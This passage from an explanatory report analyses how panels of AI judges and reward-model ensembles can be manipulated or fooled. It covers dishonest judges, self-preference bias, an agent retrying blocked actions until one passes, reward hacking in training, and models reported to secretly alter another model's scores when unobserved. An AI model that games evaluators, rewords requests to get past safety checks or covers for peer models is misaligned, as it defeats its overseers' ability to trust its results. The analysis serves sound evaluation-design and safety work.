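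Theorem 3 combines this with the impossibility result for scores. If some minimally inconsistent set of values covers three or more issues, no rule that accepts every profile can be non-manipulable, always consistent, equal in its treatment of judges, and neutral between two opposing camps. The theorem doesn't rule out the whole-panel veto, which isn't neutral because the camp that wants to block always wins.

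The usual repairs for contradictions therefore give a dishonest judge ways to manipulate the combined verdict. In the folder example with scores, the judges gave 8 and 8, 8 and 2, and 2 and 8. Taking the median on each criterion and then averaging the two medians gives an overall score of 8. Judge 2's own overall score is 5, and it can lower the combined score to 5 by reporting 2 for authorisation instead of 8. A judge can manipulate the overall score in this way even though it can't manipulate the median on any single criterion.

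Choosing the closest consistent set of answers has the same weakness. In the earlier example with seven judges, p and q had five votes each and "block" had four, so the rule allowed the action. If a judge who accepts only p falsely denies it, p drops to four votes and the rule ties between allowing and blocking. If the developer breaks ties towards blocking, the action is then blocked, which matches that judge's own verdict.

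Dietrich and List point out that judges won't necessarily manipulate the verdict when they can, since they may lack information about how the others will answer or may aim to answer truthfully. But lacking that information is little protection on a simple rubric, because a judge trying to block a positive verdict can just answer no to every item.

The theorems also assume that a judge prefers the panel's score to be close to its own honest score. A judge that aims for a high score regardless of its honest assessment can manipulate even the median. If the honest scores are 4, 6 and 8, the middle judge can raise the median from 6 to 8 by reporting 10.

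### How hard it is to find a useful lie

With a complicated decision rule, a judge may not easily see which lie would help. The premise-based procedure's result is easy to compute from honest verdicts, but Endriss and colleagues proved that deciding whether a judge can manipulate the procedure is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

The proof turns an arbitrary logical puzzle into a panel of three judges. The third judge has the deciding vote on nearly every criterion, but it can change the conclusion only by giving answers on the criteria that solve the puzzle. The agenda repeats the conclusion many times in equivalent forms, so the conclusion matters more to the judge than any disagreement about the criteria. Finding a useful lie is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

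The difficulty of computing a successful manipulation offers little security in practice. It is proven only for the worst case, and Endriss and colleagues warn against reading such results as protection. Most rubrics have much simpler rules than the puzzles in the proof. Even with an awkward rule, ten yes-or-no criteria give only 1,024 possible reports, and a program given the other judges' answers can try them all.

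### Do AI judges favour particular results?

An AI judge can distort a verdict unintentionally. If it tends to pass outputs from a related model, it gives the panel the same false "yes" that a dishonest judge would. Rules that remove the incentive to lie can't prevent this, because the judge is reporting what it found.

Clear criteria don't stop judges from favouring their own outputs either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a particular test. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed criteria that an output had failed. Dividing a judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs gives a ratio that equals 1 if there is no favouritism.

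| Judge | Ratio on coding tests | Ratio on instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 |

GPT-5's high ratio is based on few errors, because the model judged 97% of the coding tests correctly. On instruction-following, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio reliably above 1. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot, which would raise the ratio without any favouritism. But when Pombal and colleagues grouped the coding outputs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

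Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a stricter control. A judge that gets a question wrong may also be unable to tell reliably which of two answers is better, and so may choose its own wrong answer partly by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge was as likely to choose the replacement. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

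The results varied widely between models. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer 30% of the time, but it chose another model's wrong answer 6.5 points more often. On a set of general requests, Gemma-2-9B chose its own inferior answer 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 points of that remained after the correction. Roytburg and colleagues studied comparisons between two answers. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in such comparisons than with rubrics, so the correction might give different results for yes-or-no criteria.

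Judges differ in how much they favour related models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge's preference for its own family with the other judges' preference for that family. The Gemma and Llama judges gave their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than the other judges did, while the Qwen judge gave its family a rate 2.8 points lower. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that also handle images and found that every model favoured its own outputs, and that Qwen-based judges usually favoured each other's.

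There is some evidence of behaviour closer to deliberate manipulation. In the experiments for *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models acted to protect another model without being given that goal. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some altered the scores of a model they were grading when they thought no human was watching. This doesn't show that judges do the same in ordinary grading, but a developer who uses a panel to decide whether a model stays in use shouldn't assume that the judges are indifferent to the outcome.

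On the instruction-following tests, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The remaining effect can matter on a leaderboard. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about four points out of 100 higher than the five-judge majority did, after Pombal and colleagues corrected for its general leniency. DLawBench drops a judge from the same company as the model under test. This precaution is therefore reasonable for yes-or-no rubrics too, provided a replacement keeps the number of judges odd.

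### Trying until the judges agree

The model under evaluation can benefit from the judges' honest mistakes if it gets enough attempts. Suppose an action is neither authorised nor reversible, and three judges each err on each criterion 10% of the time, independently. Under the premise-based procedure, the action passes only if a majority is wrong about each criterion, which happens 0.078% of the time (0.028 × 0.028). Under the conclusion-based procedure, it passes only if at least two judges are each wrong about both criteria, which happens 0.030% of the time.

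If an agent proposes 100 such actions and the errors are independent across attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 7.5% under the premise-based procedure and 2.9% under the conclusion-based one. The agent can keep trying and use whichever attempt passes, without knowing anything about the judges. Training that reinforces high-scoring outputs selects for errors in a similar way.

Actions that fail only one criterion pass far more often. A single attempt passes 2.7% of the time under the premise-based procedure and 2.3% under the conclusion-based one. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 94% under the first and 90% under the second, so the choice of procedure hardly matters.

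It also makes little difference when the judges share mistakes. The next table again covers actions that fail both criteria and adds the whole-panel veto. The third row uses the earlier model based on Kohli's error correlation.

| Chance that at least one of 100 bad actions passes | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Whole-panel veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent judges | 7.5% | 2.9% | 0.01% |
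| One judge accepts everything, the other two are independent | 97.5% | 86.6% | 1.0% |
| Judges give identical answers in 39% of cases | 35.5% | 33.6% | 32.3% |
| Judges always give identical answers | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

A judge that accepts everything is an extreme version of one that favours its own model's outputs. The veto works well against such a judge because the other two can still stop the action. But no way of counting votes gives much protection when all three judges make the same mistake.

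Real attempts aren't independent either. A hundred rewordings of the same request tend to get the same verdict, so they give the agent fewer than a hundred independent chances. But a model that learns from each refusal can find a wording that passes much more efficiently than by random guessing. Limiting the number of attempts is a simple precaution. If the agent has to ask the user after three blocked actions, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes under the premise-based procedure is 0.2% with independent judges and 1.3% in the model with shared mistakes.

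### Ensembles of reward models

Developers have met the same problem when training language models against reward models. Beyond some point, further training raises the reward but lowers the real quality of the outputs, which researchers call overoptimisation. One remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they don't eliminate it.

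*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that Eisenstein's ensembles worked better when their members already differed before they were trained as reward models. However, every member missed some of the same faults, which the language model could still exploit.

Afrin and Shihab also worked out how far such a search can inflate a panel's score. Suppose a model produces K candidates and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. If the judges have no general leniency, that score overstates the chosen candidate's quality by at most

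√(2v ln K)

on average, where v measures how widely the panel's average error varies from one candidate to another. If the judges' errors are normally distributed and equally variable, v is the variance of one judge's errors divided by the panel's effective votes, calculated with Kohli's formula.

With 100 candidates, the upper limit on the overstatement is 3.0 standard deviations of one judge's error for a single judge and 1.4 for five independent judges. At a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's figure, the limit is 2.2 for five judges and stays above 1.9 however many judges are added. The actual overstatement may be smaller.

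A developer can't find the part of the error that all the judges share by looking at how much they disagree. If every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if those answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer can't distinguish the two cases from the judges' scores alone, so outside evidence is needed, such as human labels or a program that checks the answer. Using one stronger AI judge as the standard isn't enough, because its errors look like errors that all the other judges share.

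In one experiment, panels of up to five judges scored answers to school maths problems, with 32 candidate answers to each problem from a very small language model. Averaged over all possible panels of each size, five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did, and their scores were less inflated. But choosing by the full panel's average score gave a correct answer on only 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate. None of the alternatives tested, including taking the lowest score and giving less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, was reliably better than a plain average at finding correct answers.

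Training puts more pressure on the judges than picking from 32 candidates. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on maths problems and rewarded it with the average verdict of a panel made up of the model itself and three unrelated models. Accuracy rose at first, but with further training it fell while the panel's reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator. A developer watching only the panel's reward would have missed the decline. The evaluators were small by current standards, and stronger ones might delay it.

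*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the real quality of the trained model approaches the best achievable level as the ensemble grows, provided the reward models' errors aren't biased in a common direction. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of reward models, so halving it takes four times as many. If the reward models share a bias, they lead the trained model towards the same flawed preferences, and adding more of them doesn't remove the gap.

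### Choosing the questions and the procedure

The designer has more control over the verdict than any judge, and can change it by choosing the rubric's questions, even if every judge's opinion stays the same. Suppose all three judges agree that the user authorised a deletion, which can be undone only if the backup is both complete and recent. Judge 1 thinks it is both, Judge 2 thinks it is recent but incomplete, and Judge 3 thinks it is complete but out of date. If the judges vote on whether the deletion can be undone, two vote no and the panel blocks it. If they instead vote separately on whether the backup is complete and whether it is recent, each question gets two yes votes and the premise-based procedure allows the deletion.

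Under an "every criterion" rule, a designer can therefore keep splitting criteria to favor approval or merge them to favor refusal. Either choice can be hard to challenge, because both versions of the rubric in the backup example seem natural.

The wording of a question matters most when the panel requires more than a simple majority. Suppose a panel of five needs four votes to establish anything, and three judges think an action can be undone. If the rubric's question is "Can the action be undone?", only three judges say yes, so the panel hasn't established that it can, and the program blocks the action. If the question is "Is the action irreversible?", only two judges say yes, so no objection is established and the program allows the action.

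Wording can also change how the judges answer. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured their own outputs more on negatively worded criteria, which describe a fault and lower the score when the output has it. Self-preference was even stronger for some topics, such as communication and emergency referrals. On the instruction-following tests, removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. A developer can treat frequent disagreement as a warning sign, but should try rewriting such criteria before deleting them, because a designer could also use deletion to remove criteria that a favoured model fails.

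The designer has the most power after seeing the answers. Suppose three judges have each answered both criteria in the folder rubric, and the designer then decides how to use their answers. The table shows how often the designer could get either verdict. The first column of figures assumes that every judge answers at random and independently, and the second uses the earlier model in which the judges give the same row 70% of the time.

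| What the designer chooses afterwards | Random, independent answers | Same row 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based or conclusion-based procedure | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Which one judge to rely on | 56% | 17% |
| Which judge rules on which criterion | 70% | 21% |

The designer has far more control over the verdict when choosing which judge specializes in each criterion than when choosing the procedure. Blocking takes only one judge who would say "no" on either criterion, and allowing takes one judge who would say "yes" on the first and a different judge who would say "yes" on the second. Rerunning the judges also gives the designer more control. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports an average reversal rate of 13.6%. If each rerun independently had that chance of reversing the original result, a designer who could rerun a judgment five times would get at least one reversal 52% of the time.

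Fixing the rule in advance removes all of these options. The designer needs to settle the criteria and their exact wording, the judges and their versions, the thresholds and tie-breaks, the number of runs, and what happens when a judge's reply is unreadable. Outsiders can check that the designer kept to the rule if it is published. If they also have each judge's answers, they can recompute the verdicts under other rules and see how many change.

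A designer can still build a bias into the rule at the start. Someone who has already tested the judges knows which are lenient and which criteria a favoured model tends to fail. A benchmark that compares companies' models would be safer if people with no stake in the results chose the rubric and the panel.

Publishing the rule also makes it easier to exploit, because developers can train their models on the published criteria. As in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this can raise the score without improving the answers. A benchmark's maintainers can publish the decision rule and procedure but keep some cases and their criteria private. To show that they didn't change the private files later, they can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the files.
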